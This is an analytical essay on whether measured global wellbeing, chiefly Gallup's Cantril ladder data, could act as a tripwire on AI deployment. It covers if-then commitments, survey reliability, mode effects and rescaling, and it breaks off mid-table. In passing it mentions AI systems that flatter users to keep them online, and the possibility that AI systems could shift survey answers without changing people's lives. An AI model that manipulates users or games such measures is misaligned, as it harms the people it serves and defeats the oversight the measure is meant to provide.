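# Could measured global wellbeing serve as a tripwire on AI deployment?

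## What would it mean to use global wellbeing as a tripwire on AI?

Subjective wellbeing is how people say they evaluate and experience their lives. Since 2005, the polling company Gallup has asked people in most countries the same few questions about it, and researchers use the answers to compare countries and track each one over time. More recently, some people who work on AI policy have suggested that governments and companies should judge AI by such measures, alongside capability, safety and profit.

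A tripwire is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that triggers a set response. If average wellbeing across the world fell by an agreed amount, governments or AI companies would have to review, limit or halt the deployment of powerful AI, meaning its availability outside the organisation that built it. To use illustrative numbers, governments might take the world average over three years as a baseline. If the average then stayed 0.2 points below it (on a scale from 0 to 10) for two years running, no company could release a more capable model until an independent panel had looked for the cause. Somebody would have to choose the survey question, the kind of average, the size of the fall and the response, and making those choices would be much of the difficulty.

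### Objective, constraint or trigger

A wellbeing measure could steer AI in three ways that are easy to confuse, and all three appear in *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026). The paper proposes that "flourishing", a broad notion of lives and their surroundings going well, should be a main criterion of success for AI.

They use it as an objective when they write down what an AI system should maximise:

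$$R = \alpha \Pi + \beta F$$

Here Π is the usual target, such as profit or engagement, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. They use flourishing as a constraint when they say an organisation should ordinarily approve or expand a use of AI only if no important dimension of flourishing falls below a pre-agreed threshold. They also treat it as something close to a trigger when they suggest that declines in flourishing may give early warning of trouble "long before catastrophic failures become visible".

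Wellbeing has to be measured most accurately if it is used as an objective. Anyone who pushes hard on a number tends to find the gaps between it and what it stands for (Goodhart's law), so the measure has to be right nearly everywhere. A constraint that nobody may ever breach requires prediction, because the company has to know a system's effect on wellbeing before release. A company could conceivably predict that effect for one employer's new software, using a pilot and a comparison group, but not for the world average, where a survey can show a breach only after it has happened.

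A trigger can work with a less accurate measure than an objective needs. Serious harm has to move the number visibly and soon enough for the response to help, and ordinary events must rarely move it as much. The level itself can be wrong. If people everywhere overstated their wellbeing by the same half point every year, a fall of half a point would still show. Unlike an objective, a trigger also needs somebody who is bound to act when it goes off.

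AI companies already make commitments of this kind, usually called "if-then commitments", but the conditions concern what their models can do rather than how people fare. A company names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. It tests new models for that capability and promises particular safeguards if the tests find it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all follow roughly this pattern. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not shown that the model had crossed its threshold for help with such weapons, but it applied a stricter tier of security and deployment safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. A wellbeing tripwire would need a similar rule for unclear evidence, since the evidence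 would usually be unclear.

In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of that policy, which separates the steps it will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry. A company can change a tripwire that it wrote itself. One attraction of a worldwide survey is that no AI company drafts the questions. The drawback is that wellbeing falls only after people have been hurt, whereas a company can test a capability before release.

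### What the surveys measure

Researchers usually divide subjective wellbeing into three parts. Life evaluation is a person's overall judgement of their life. Affect is what they felt over a short period, such as worry or enjoyment yesterday. Eudaimonia is roughly the sense that their life is worthwhile.

The standard question for life evaluation is the Cantril ladder, which the psychologist Hadley Cantril published in 1965. Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, "the worst possible life for you", to 10, "the best possible life for you" (*Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook*, 2026). People pick the step where "you personally feel you stand at this time", then give their best guess of the step they will stand on in about five years. Gallup counts them as "thriving" if they answer 7 or higher for now and 8 or higher for the future, and as "suffering" if both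 answers are 4 or lower.

Because the question includes the words "for you," each person sets their own top and bottom of the scale, so it can be used in both a fishing village and a financial district without anyone having to define a good life for both. But if people's idea of the best possible life changes, the same number will mean something different, which researchers call rescaling.

To measure affect, Gallup's interviewers ask yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether the person smiled or laughed a lot, or felt worry during a lot of the day. The negative questions cover physical pain, worry, sadness, stress and anger. The positive questions cover enjoyment, laughter, feeling well-rested, being treated with respect, and learning or doing something interesting.

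Eudaimonia is the least settled of the three. Martela and Ryan (2023) propose that national statistics cover it by asking about psychological functioning, with the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (roughly, closeness to others) at the core. Britain's statistics office asks people more directly how far they feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile. None of the indexes Gallup builds from its ladder and daily-experience questions includes an item like this. A tripwire based on those indexes would therefore cover two parts of wellbeing and mostly miss the third. That gap matters because a loss of purpose is one of the harms people most often expect if AI takes over their work.

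### How Gallup collects the answers

The Gallup World Poll is the only realistic basis for a global measure today. Gallup surveys people aged 15 and over in more than 150 countries and areas, home to more than 98% of the world's adults. It typically interviews 1,000 people in each, and more in some large countries (3,009 in India in 2023). As an indication of the total, the latest World Risk Poll, part of the same survey, included 143,459 interviews in 140 countries, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *About the Poll*.

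Gallup interviews people by phone for about half an hour in North America, Western Europe, the richer parts of Asia and the Gulf states. In most other places it interviews them at home for about an hour. For the home visits, Gallup draws 100 to 125 small areas across the country. In each area, the interviewer starts from a fixed address, keeps to the right and tries every third household until eight or ten interviews are complete. A computer picks the respondent at random from everyone in the household aged 15 or over. Gallup then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population by age and gender, and by education or social status where good data exist.

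Gallup surveys many countries once a year, some twice a year, and others less than once a year. Fieldwork usually takes two to four weeks, but the 2023 survey in India ran from the end of September to late December, and the one in Singapore ran from August into January 2024. A world average for a given year therefore combines answers from different months, and a shock in June would affect that year's figures for some countries but not others.

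Gallup has also changed how it collects its data. In 2020 the pandemic forced it to do all its interviews by telephone, and most of the countries that had switched did not return to home visits until 2021 or 2022. In 2023 it used a web questionnaire in China, and in 26 other countries it mixed telephone and web answers, many of them from panels that people had volunteered to join. Such changes can move a trend line even if nobody's life has changed. The recorded share of people with internet access on their phones jumped in some regions in 2020 because Gallup had begun to reach people there by phone. A tripwire would need a rule for years like these, and China's switch to the web matters especially because its population is so large. Gallup also warns that people under authoritarian governments may hold back, which could inflate their countries' scores.

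### Where the world stands now

The most recent country figures are average ladder scores for 2023 to 2025. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, ranks 147 countries by these scores. Finland is highest at 7.76 and Afghanistan lowest at 1.45. The United States scores 6.82, China 6.07 and India 4.54.

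The world figure depends on how these scores are combined. Averaging the 147 scores with equal weight for each country gives about 5.65. For 2024 alone, Happier Lives Institute's *6 lessons about world happiness from the World Happiness Report* gives 5.5 with countries weighted equally and 5.3 with countries weighted by population. Gallup reports a global median of 5.9 for the same year. The 2024 figure could therefore be 5.3, 5.5 or 5.9 without any disagreement about what people answered. A tripwire set at "below 5.4" would already have gone off using the population-weighted average, while the median would have been 0.5 points above the threshold.

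Helliwell and colleagues compare life evaluations in 136 countries between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. They rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41. Eight countries lost more than a full point, most of them in or near zones of major conflict, which suggests that it usually takes a severe shock to lower a national average that much. Young people became happier in most countries, but among people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, scores fell by 0.86 points on average, a drop that would barely show in a single global average.

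The choice of wellbeing measure would probably decide whether the tripwire ever fired. Life evaluations on the ladder have risen slowly in most countries, while negative emotions have become more common in every region of the world over roughly the same period. A tripwire based on the ladder would not have prompted a review of AI, but one based on worry and sadness might have done so years ago, quite possibly for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

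### The nearest proposals

A global wellbeing tripwire would require someone to slow or stop AI if the worldwide average in wellbeing surveys fell. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for one, though several proposals include parts of it.

The proposal closest in spirit ties public subsidies to public happiness. *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies* (2026), a June working paper that Royal Society Open Science accepted in August, sets out the idea. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues explain in *Rethinking EU AI policy* (2026) that the public already supports AI companies through tax breaks, direct funding, weaker regulation and privileged access to land, water, electricity and data. They argue that, in return, policymakers who grant or extend a subsidy should require the company to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and then hold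 it to the prediction.

They build the measure from relatedness, competence and autonomy, the same needs that Martela and Ryan put at the core of eudaimonia. They name a way AI could harm each one: chatbots that imitate empathy can crowd out human company, generative AI can deskill students, and systems that flatter users to keep them online can weaken their control over their own choices. The scheme is attractive because the company has to commit to a claim in advance, but it is still far from a tripwire. It tests whether one company has delivered a promised gain, and a subsidy is at stake, so it puts little pressure on a company that takes no public support. A fall in happiness across Europe would not by itself trigger any action.

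An older effort is IEEE 7010, a recommended practice that the engineers' association IEEE published in 2020 for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human wellbeing. Developers choose indicators across areas such as health, work, community and life satisfaction, collect data, and use the results to improve the product. The standard is voluntary and sets no threshold at which a developer must stop. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) mentions it among the frameworks that could guide design and deployment, but adds that it remains unclear whether the available frameworks and metrics are good enough to do so.

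Ruan and colleagues come closest to a decision rule. Their "Flourishing Metrics" cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and combine survey answers with records such as sickness absence and suicide rates. They define "Return on Flourishing" as the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent. Besides a positive return, approval requires that no important dimension fall below its threshold, that no substantially affected group suffer an unacceptable loss, that the result hold up under other reasonable weights and assumptions, and that the system do at least as well as feasible alternatives.

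Ruan and colleagues work through an invented case. A company brings generative AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months, starting with some business units and using the later ones for comparison. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, less financial security and less meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business appraisal. Under the proposed rule, the company has to redesign the system and measure again before expanding its use. Much of the rule's appeal comes from the comparison group, and a global average has none because it includes everyone. Ruan and colleagues say they have not calibrated their weights or run a field trial. They also regard surveys alone as too costly and too slow for fast-moving settings.

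### The case for and the case against

A wellbeing tripwire is appealing because it measures outcomes. It can detect harm from unemployment, loneliness, manipulation or a cause nobody foresaw, as long as the harm is wide enough and people's answers reflect it, whereas a capability threshold protects people only from dangers that somebody anticipated in time to write a test. It also lets people judge their own lives, so experts don't have to agree on a theory of the good life. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* makes the related point that the lack of an agreed theory has never stopped people from pursuing wellbeing, and that imperfect measures can be workable if everyone keeps their flaws in mind. The survey infrastructure already exists, with nearly two decades of data from before and during the spread of modern AI.

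One objection to the tripwire is that average wellbeing changes little and late. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people died and almost everyone lost ordinary contact with others, yet life evaluations showed what Helliwell and colleagues call an "astonishing stability", which they credit to an outbreak of kindness and the spread of online contact. A harm from AI would therefore have to be worse than a pandemic to register, at least in life evaluations. The published scores are also three-year averages, which dampen the effect of sudden events further. van der Maden and colleagues describe the same mismatch in product design, where wellbeing changes slowly and AI optimisation runs fast. By the time the average had clearly dropped, companies might have replaced the responsible systems several times, or the economy might depend on them so heavily that withdrawing them would do its own damage.

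It would also be hard to tell whether AI had caused a fall in wellbeing. The Gradient observes that wellbeing depends on the rest of a person's life in messy ways, so even the effect of a single app is hard to isolate. Wars, recessions and elections also change people's survey answers. An AI company facing a costly halt would argue, perhaps correctly, that such events had caused the fall.

People disagree about the tripwire largely because they expect different kinds of harm. It looks close to useless against a sudden catastrophe. But if AI gradually made life worse for very many people, in a way that no safety test had covered and that a change of policy could still reverse, a slow survey might be among the few things able to catch it. Nobody knows how many harms fit that description.

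### What a tripwire would have to pass

Even for slow and widespread harm, a wellbeing tripwire works only if a fairly long chain of conditions holds. If any one of them fails, the tripwire could give a false alarm or miss the harm.

1. Answers have to track how people's lives are going (validity).
2. People have to go on using the scale in the same way, and still report a harm after they have lived with it for a while (stability).
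3. A 6 in one country has to mean much the same as a 6 in another, or the method of combining countries has to cope with the difference (comparability).
4. A harm worth stopping has to move the number by more than sampling error and the usual ups and downs (sensitivity).
5. The movement has to show while a response can still do some good (speed).
6. Investigators need a reasonable chance of telling whether AI caused the fall (attribution).
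7. Companies, governments and AI systems must be unable to shift the answers without changing people's lives (resistance to gaming).
8. Somebody has to hold the authority to act, and an action has to exist that would plausibly help (a workable response).

Meeting one test can make another harder to meet. Waiting for two bad years in a row reduces false alarms but delays the warning by a year. Tracking many countries and many questions catches more kinds of harm but makes it more likely that chance variation will trigger a false alarm. The eighth test depends on all the others, because few governments would halt a profitable technology based on a number they had reason to doubt.

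## Do answers to wellbeing questions track how people's lives are going?

Survey researchers judge whether a question is reliable, meaning that the same person gives a similar answer soon afterwards, and whether it is valid, meaning that the answer reflects what it is supposed to reflect. A question can be reliable without being valid. For example, people would give very consistent answers about their shoe size, but those answers wouldn't show how their lives were going. A tripwire could still work with fairly unreliable answers, as long as the average drops when people's lives get worse.

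### How consistent the answers are

In *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, Krueger and Schkade (2008) interviewed 229 women on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. The correlation between their two answers about life satisfaction was 0.59, where 1 means the first answers predict the second perfectly and 0 means they don't help at all. The women also kept a diary of their feelings, which was used to calculate "net affect" (positive feelings minus negative ones, weighted by duration). The correlation for net affect was 0.64, so feelings on a single day were about as steady as judgements of a whole life.

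Some of the inconsistency could be real change, but probably not much, because answers differ even within an hour, when few people's lives change. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes a study in which interviewers asked people about their life satisfaction at the beginning and end of the same hour. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.62.

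Panel studies, which interview the same people year after year, allow a better estimate. Researchers can separate the part of an answer that persists or drifts slowly from the part that disappears by the next interview. Treating all of the second part as error gives a reliability of about 0.67 for a single life satisfaction question. This slightly underestimates reliability, because some temporary changes are real. A bad few months at work, for example, can lower someone's answer and be over a year later. Lucas and Donnellan (2012), in *Estimating the reliability of single-item life satisfaction measures*, used people's satisfaction with particular parts of their lives to distinguish real temporary changes from error. Across four national panels with more than 68,000 people, this raised the estimates by 16% on average, to about 0.75.

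Asking more questions gives a steadier score for each person. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* argues for using a five-question scale because its total was more stable than any of the five questions alone. But Cheung and Lucas (2014), in *Assessing the validity of single-item life satisfaction measures*, compared single questions with the same scale in Washington state, Oregon and Germany, and found that both correlated very similarly with other facts about people's lives. Gallup's use of a single ladder question is therefore less of a weakness than it looks.

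Random error is even less of a weakness in a national average, because answers that are too high largely cancel out those that are too low. Suppose that the answers in some country have a standard deviation of 2 points and a reliability of 0.67. A third of the variance is then noise, and a typical person's answer is off by a bit more than a point (√(0.33 × 4) ≈ 1.15). That is far too imprecise to show whether one person's life has become 0.2 points worse. But in a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the standard error of the average (roughly, how far it tends to be from the true figure) is only 2/√1000, or 0.063. Without any noise in the answers, it would still be 0.052.

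Reliability is harder to interpret for questions about feelings, because feelings are expected to change over time. Germany's long-running household panel asks how often people felt angry, worried, happy or sad in the past four weeks. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* reports a correlation of 0.54 between answers given four to seven weeks apart. The second answers covered different weeks, so the correlation may be below 1 partly because people's feelings had changed.

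### Do other signs agree with the answers?

Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so researchers look for things that ought to go with it. One of these is the opinion of people who know the respondent. Across 44 samples with nearly 9,000 participants, the average correlation between people's ratings of their own wellbeing and ratings by informants such as friends or relatives was 0.42, a figure that Lucas cites as evidence of validity. It sounds low, but noise in either rating pulls the correlation down. The standard correction is to divide by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

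$$\frac{0.42}{\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.67}} \approx 0.63$$

This assumes that informants are about as consistent as the people they describe. A correlation of 0.63 would be substantial agreement, although informants may partly be repeating what those people have told them.

Answers also predict what happens to people later. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive of Their Behavior* describes a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets standards for official statistics, lists links between answers and later physical and mental health, success at work and voting. These findings show that people don't pick numbers at random, but a common cause, such as a gloomy temperament, could still explain both low answers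 and bad outcomes.

A tripwire depends on averages for whole populations, and there is some evidence that these also track how people's lives are going. Economists can estimate how pleasant a place is from the lower wages and higher housing costs people accept to live there. A ranking of American states based on this kind of objective data correlates with a ranking by residents' life satisfaction, adjusted for their circumstances. However, this evidence compares different places, while a tripwire has to compare the same places over time.

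### Do people act on the numbers they give?

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, offer probably the best single piece of evidence. They compare people's satisfaction scores with what those people do next. Someone who leaves a job, a partner or a home was presumably unhappy with it, so a meaningful satisfaction score should have been low beforehand. This is their response to sceptics who say that happiness has no units, so an "8 out of 10" is a made-up number.

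Kaiser and Oswald used three national panels that followed people for decades: Germany from 1984 to 2018, the United Kingdom from 1996 to 2020 and Australia from 2001 to 2020. Together these supplied about 700,000 observations. Each year people rated their satisfaction with their housing, partner (family life, in Germany), job and health. Kaiser and Oswald checked whether each person moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital in the following year.

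The first test compared two statistical models. One predicted the event from the single satisfaction number, and the other from a set of facts that included income, employment, marital status, number of children, education and region. Both models allowed for age, the survey year and each person's usual tendency to leave. The test covered four events in three countries, and the model using the satisfaction number predicted better in nine of the twelve comparisons.

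Where the satisfaction model did better, the margin was often small. For moving house in Germany, it explained 9.1% of the variation, compared with 8.9% for the model based on people's circumstances. Its clearest advantage was for British job changes, at 4.4% against 2.0%. It did worse on Australian housing and on hospital visits in Britain and Australia, even though the other model contained no objective measures of health. Still, it is impressive that a single survey answer can predict these outcomes about as well as a dozen facts about someone's circumstances.

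The second result matters more for a tripwire, which would depend on changes in wellbeing scores. Kaiser and Oswald found that the chance of leaving fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose. In the British data, people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had about a 10% chance of quitting, according to Scientific American. The pattern held when Kaiser and Oswald compared people only with themselves. Someone whose satisfaction dropped below their own usual level became more likely to leave, so changes in the score are informative and a gloomy temperament can't explain the result.

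The straight line bears on an old dispute about whether these answers can be averaged. An average makes sense only if the steps on the scale are about equally large, which economists call cardinality. If the answers are only ordinal, a 7 is better than a 6, but nobody knows by how much. If half of a country drops from 8 to 7 while the other half rises from 3 to 4, the average stays the same, but the country is better off if the step from 3 to 4 is twice as big as the step from 7 to 8. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that "ordinal or cardinal" is too narrow a choice, and that researchers should ask how close to cardinal the answers are.

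Kaiser and Oswald's graphs suggest that the numbers people report are roughly in proportion to how they feel, but don't prove it. How people feel affects both the number they report and their chance of leaving. A straight line between the number and the chance of leaving could mean that both are in proportion to the feeling, or that both curve in the same way as the feeling changes. The second would be quite a coincidence across four kinds of decision and three countries, since deciding whether to leave a flat is presumably a different calculation from deciding whether to leave a marriage.

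The evidence is also thinnest for low scores and poorer countries, where a tripwire would need it most. On the German and Australian scales, most answers lie between 7 and 10, and a straight line fits well in that range. A serious harm would push people below it, where many people in poorer countries already are. Kaiser and Oswald say that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds in those countries. They also did not test the ladder, which asks people to judge their life as a whole. That judgement is less closely tied to any one decision than job satisfaction is to leaving a job.

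### Mood and weather

The best-known criticism of these questions, made by psychologists, is that people make up an answer on the spot from whatever is on their mind. In experiments published in 1983, Schwarz and Clore had people write about happy or sad events, or phoned them on days with pleasant or unpleasant weather, and found large differences in how satisfied they said they were with their lives. If that were typical, a national average would partly reflect the weather on the day of the survey.

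Lucas replies that the original experiments were far too small, since studies of this type averaged 11 people per group. Nine replications used samples five to ten times as large and found effects less than a tenth the size. A study of almost a million Americans found that the weather had no systematic effect on their answers. Large studies of question order have mostly found small effects. An exception is Deaton's finding that political questions in a Gallup survey lowered the answers that followed them.

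This is a good defence of the surveys, but an effect that psychologists consider small could still be large enough to set off a tripwire. The replications put the effect of mood at around 0.15 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 0.3 points on the ladder, more than the 0.2-point fall in the earlier example of a trigger. The effect would matter only if most of the world were in a worse mood when interviewers called. Gallup spreads its interviews over many months, so that seems unlikely except after an event so bad that a review might be reasonable anyway.

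### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging does nothing about an error that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. The average that a survey reports in year *t* can be written as

$$M_t = W_t + b_t + e_t$$

where *W* is true average wellbeing, *b* is the shared error and *e* is what remains of the random errors. The change from one year to the next is then

$$\Delta M = \Delta W + \Delta b + \Delta e$$

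If *b* is the same every year, Δ*b* is zero, so a steady overstatement doesn't distort the measured change. People may well exaggerate their happiness to a stranger out of politeness or pride, which researchers call social desirability bias. But if a government became more repressive and people grew more afraid to complain, *b* would rise as their lives got worse.

The more ordinary danger is a change in how the survey reaches people. People report higher wellbeing by phone than face to face, according to the OECD. They tend to report lower wellbeing on the web than in either kind of interview, although that difference may be small and some studies find no significant one. The web result is consistent with social desirability, since no interviewer is listening. It is less clear why people report higher wellbeing by phone than in person, though one practical difference is that a visiting interviewer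 can show a card with the scale on it.

This could set off a tripwire even if nobody were worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that web answers are 0.4 points lower than phone answers. If Gallup moved half of the world's interviews from phone to web, the global average would fall by 0.2 points. Moving a single country with a sixth of the world's people would cause a third of that drop. Requiring two bad years in a row wouldn't help, because the web answers would be just as low in the second year. Gallup did move China to the web in 2023.

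A change of survey method can also hide a real fall in wellbeing. Gallup's move from home visits to phone calls in 2020 would tend to raise the scores people gave, so it may partly explain why life evaluations stayed stable during the pandemic, except in countries where Gallup already used the phone.

When a statistics office changes its questions, the OECD recommends giving the old version to one part of the sample and the new version to another, so that analysts can measure the difference and adjust the earlier figures. It also encourages offices to estimate and publish the effects of switching between in-person, phone and web surveys. The rules for a tripwire could require that the old and new methods be run side by side to measure the effect of any change before the tripwire uses the new method's results.

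The OECD's other advice is mostly about keeping *b* still. Its guidelines tell survey designers to:

- put wellbeing questions near the start, ideally straight after the screening questions, and never directly after questions about income, politics, employment or crime
- use the recommended wording exactly, and check translations by translating them back
- use a scale from 0 to 10 with words only at the two ends, such as "not at all satisfied" and "completely satisfied", because labels like "somewhat satisfied" are hard to translate consistently
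- survey at the same time each year and spread interviews across the days of the week

### What the ladder brings to mind

Gallup's question words its scale differently, and the image of a ladder may affect the answers. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (2024), Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues tested this by randomly giving 1,581 British adults one of five versions of the question: the original, one without the ladder, one that also dropped the words "bottom" and "top", and two that asked about the happiest or the most harmonious life. After answering, people described in their own words what the top of the scale meant to them.

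With the original ladder, 17.3% of the words people used were about power or money. Removing the ladder lowered that share by 6 percentage points, and removing the words "bottom" and "top" as well lowered it by about 10 in total. People who saw the ladder wrote more about being rich and successful. Those who didn't see it wrote more about health and family, and when they mentioned money, they more often meant security. The ladder scores were also more closely tied to how people ranked their own social status.

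Many people didn't want to be at the top of the ladder. When Nilsson and colleagues asked which level people would prefer, the average was 8.4 on the original ladder and 8.9 without the ladder image. Fewer than a third of those who saw the original chose 10. This is odd, because 10 is supposed to be the best possible life *for you*. Perhaps some people took it to mean a life of wealth and status, which they didn't want.

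The ladder is hardly a disguised question about income, since more than four-fifths of the words had nothing to do with power or money, though the study covered only one country. The usual alternative, a plain question about life satisfaction, correlates at about 0.75 with the ladder and may share some of its slant toward power and money. The ladder's wording stays the same from year to year, so this slant won't cause a false alarm by itself.

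However, the ladder's slant towards money and status could cause a tripwire to miss social harms. If AI made people richer but lonelier, the extra money might affect their answers more than the loneliness, and the average could rise while scores on a question about harmony fell. A tripwire for social harms would work better with a different question, or at least a second one alongside the ladder.

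### What an accurate answer would still leave out

Even if a survey had none of these faults and every answer accurately reported how the person judged their life, whether the average measured wellbeing would depend on what wellbeing is. Hedonists think it is a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

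The ladder fits most naturally with another view, that a life goes well for someone if that person judges that it does. This view is attractive because nobody else can overrule people's judgements about their own lives. The philosopher L. W. Sumner has defended a version that requires the judgement to be informed and free from manipulation.

But the view has strange consequences. If someone woke up convinced that only fame matters, their rating of their life could drop from the top of the scale to the bottom, and on this view their wellbeing would have collapsed too, even though nothing else had changed. Anyone could reach perfect wellbeing by lowering their standards. And because babies can't judge their lives as a whole, nothing could be good or bad for them, which is very hard to believe. Sumner's conditions do little to help, since a person who is well informed and free from manipulation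 can still change their mind about what matters.

Someone who accepts these objections to treating life satisfaction as the whole of wellbeing can still use the data. People who judge that their lives are going badly usually have reasons, such as pain, loneliness or failure at something they care about, and most theories of wellbeing count those as bad. So life satisfaction is useful but imperfect evidence of wellbeing, and what it misses depends on the theory.

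A hedonist would worry about people who rate their lives highly but spend their days anxious, and would rather use Gallup's questions about yesterday. A desire theorist would worry that people can answer only from what they believe. Someone whose partner is secretly unfaithful may rate their life a 9 and be mistaken about whether they have what they want. On an objective-list view, a student who lets a chatbot do all their coursework could lose something important and remain perfectly satisfied. This resembles the deskilling that worries Wachter and colleagues, and neither the ladder nor the questions about yesterday would reliably detect the loss.

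The OECD considers all three parts of subjective wellbeing worth measuring for their own sake, without choosing between the theories. It treats subjective wellbeing as only one part of a good life, alongside others such as health, income and safety. It wants every country to ask its shortened core set of questions at least once a year. These cover satisfaction with life, the sense that what one does is worthwhile, and pain. The question about doing worthwhile things would fill the gap in Gallup's indexes.

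The OECD also endorses something close to the tripwire's basic idea, saying that governments can use these data as an early warning of later problems, particularly in health, and to notice discontent that economic figures don't show. For tracking change it prefers the mean to the median, because with only eleven possible answers the median can stay the same even when many people's answers change. It recommends publishing the share of people below a fixed score as well, after checking that this share is consistent with the rest of the distribution.

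Close to 90% of OECD countries now ask about life satisfaction in their official household surveys. A fall in Gallup's ladder but in none of those surveys would probably reflect a problem with Gallup's methods, while a fall in both would be much harder to dismiss. But most people live outside the OECD, and for many of them no comparable second survey exists.

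## Do people keep using the answer scale in the same way?

An error that everyone shares does little harm to a tripwire if it stays the same from year to year. But part of it may shift, because people can change how they turn their satisfaction into a number. Researchers call this step the reporting function. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) compares it to marking essays. Two teachers may agree about how good an essay is and still give it different grades because one is stricter.

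A survey records the score people give their lives, but not the standard they use to choose it. According to *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024), researchers normally assume that the steps of the scale are equal, that different people use it in the same way, and that each person uses it in the same way over time. A tripwire depends most on the last assumption. If people began to judge their own lives more strictly, the average would fall even though nobody was worse off, and if they became more lenient, it could hold steady even while people were being harmed.

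### When the ends of the scale move

A simple model of how people answer the ladder question is

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \frac{\text{latent wellbeing} - \text{worst imagined}}{\text{best imagined} - \text{worst imagined}}$$

Latent wellbeing is how satisfied the person really is, in units that nobody can observe. Suppose it is 50, and the worst and best lives the person can imagine are at 20 and 80. The score is 10 × (50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 5. If latent wellbeing then falls to 40 and the best imaginable life falls to 60, while the worst stays at 20, the score is 10 × (40 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 5, so the survey doesn't detect the fall in wellbeing.

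The same model can produce a false alarm. If latent wellbeing stays at 50 and the best imaginable life rises from 80 to 82.5, the score drops to 4.8. That drop would set off the example trigger of 0.2 points if it happened to everyone and lasted two years. AI could conceivably cause it just by raising expectations, if people spent years hearing about cures and leisure that had not yet reached them.

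Rescaling is different from adaptation, in which latent wellbeing itself recovers. Fabian's example of adaptation is someone who stops being embarrassed by a scar on their forearm and so feels better, though the scar is still there. With rescaling alone, the person would feel as bad as before but give a higher rating.

Fabian's main illustration of rescaling comes from a lottery that New Zealand uses to give visas to people from Tonga. Two to five years after the draw, researchers asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ladder running from the poorest people to the rich. The winners had moved to New Zealand and typically earned much more in real terms, yet they put themselves no higher than the losers did. When asked where they had stood in Tonga, the winners put themselves an average of 0.75 rungs below their current position. They apparently thought they had moved up, but they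 were now using the scale differently.

People near the top of a scale have another reason to change how they use it. Someone whose life keeps improving may still answer 8, to leave room for further improvement or to avoid implying that this is the best life they could have. Fabian suggests this might help explain why average life satisfaction in rich countries seems stuck below about 8.

### The Easterlin paradox

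At any one time, richer people and richer countries report higher satisfaction, but a country's average often stays flat through decades of economic growth. This is the Easterlin paradox, which the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974. Some economists dispute it, and China and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe don't fit the pattern. Easterlin also noticed that people tend to rate their past lives lower than their present ones, which is odd if the average has not risen.

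Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, compare two explanations. Easterlin's own is the "hedonic treadmill": aspirations rise along with incomes, so people end up no more satisfied than before. The alternative is that people do become more satisfied but also grade their lives more strictly. If *c* stands for someone's circumstances, *a* for their aspirations, *h* for latent wellbeing and *f* for the reporting function, the two explanations are

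$$\text{treadmill: } \text{score} = f(h(c, a)) \qquad \text{rescaling: } \text{score} = f(h(c), a)$$

In the treadmill explanation, aspirations change how people feel, while in the rescaling explanation they change only the number people report. Both produce the same flat line in reported wellbeing, so the usual survey data can't tell them apart. Prati and Senik say no study has definitively separated the two, and they don't claim to either. They work out what the history of American wellbeing would look like if rescaling were the whole explanation.

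Prati and Senik's method uses a question that Hadley Cantril's team, and later Gallup, asked Americans between 1959 and 2008 about which step of the ladder they had stood on five years earlier. People presumably answer it using the scale they have in mind today, so their present and remembered scores are in the same units. The average American answer for the present was 6.58 in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, a rise of 0.23 points. But in 1964 people rated their lives of five years earlier at 5.92 on average, which implies a gain of 0.89. Prati and Senik attribute most of the difference to people using a stricter scale in 1964.

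They still have to assume how the scale moved, because two answers aren't enough to locate both ends. They try one version in which the worst possible life stays fixed and only the best one moves, and another in which both ends move together by the same amount. Linking the surveys into a chain, they find that American wellbeing rose from 6.6 to 17.2 in the first version and to 12.7 in the second, measured on the 1959 scale. Income per person almost tripled over the same period. The reported average shows no clear trend within any of the three survey series that make up the record.

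Prati and Senik expect the truth to lie somewhere between the reported line, which would mean no rescaling, and the corrected line, which would mean no adaptation. They consider both extremes implausible, so they don't conclude that Americans became twice as happy.

### The pandemic and the war in Ukraine

A tripwire is meant to detect bad years, and Prati and Senik apply the same correction to three of them. The corrected scores in each row all use a single year's scale.

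| Country and years | Reported average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 to 7.69 | 7.30 to 6.71 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 to 6.72 | 6.72 to 6.61 |
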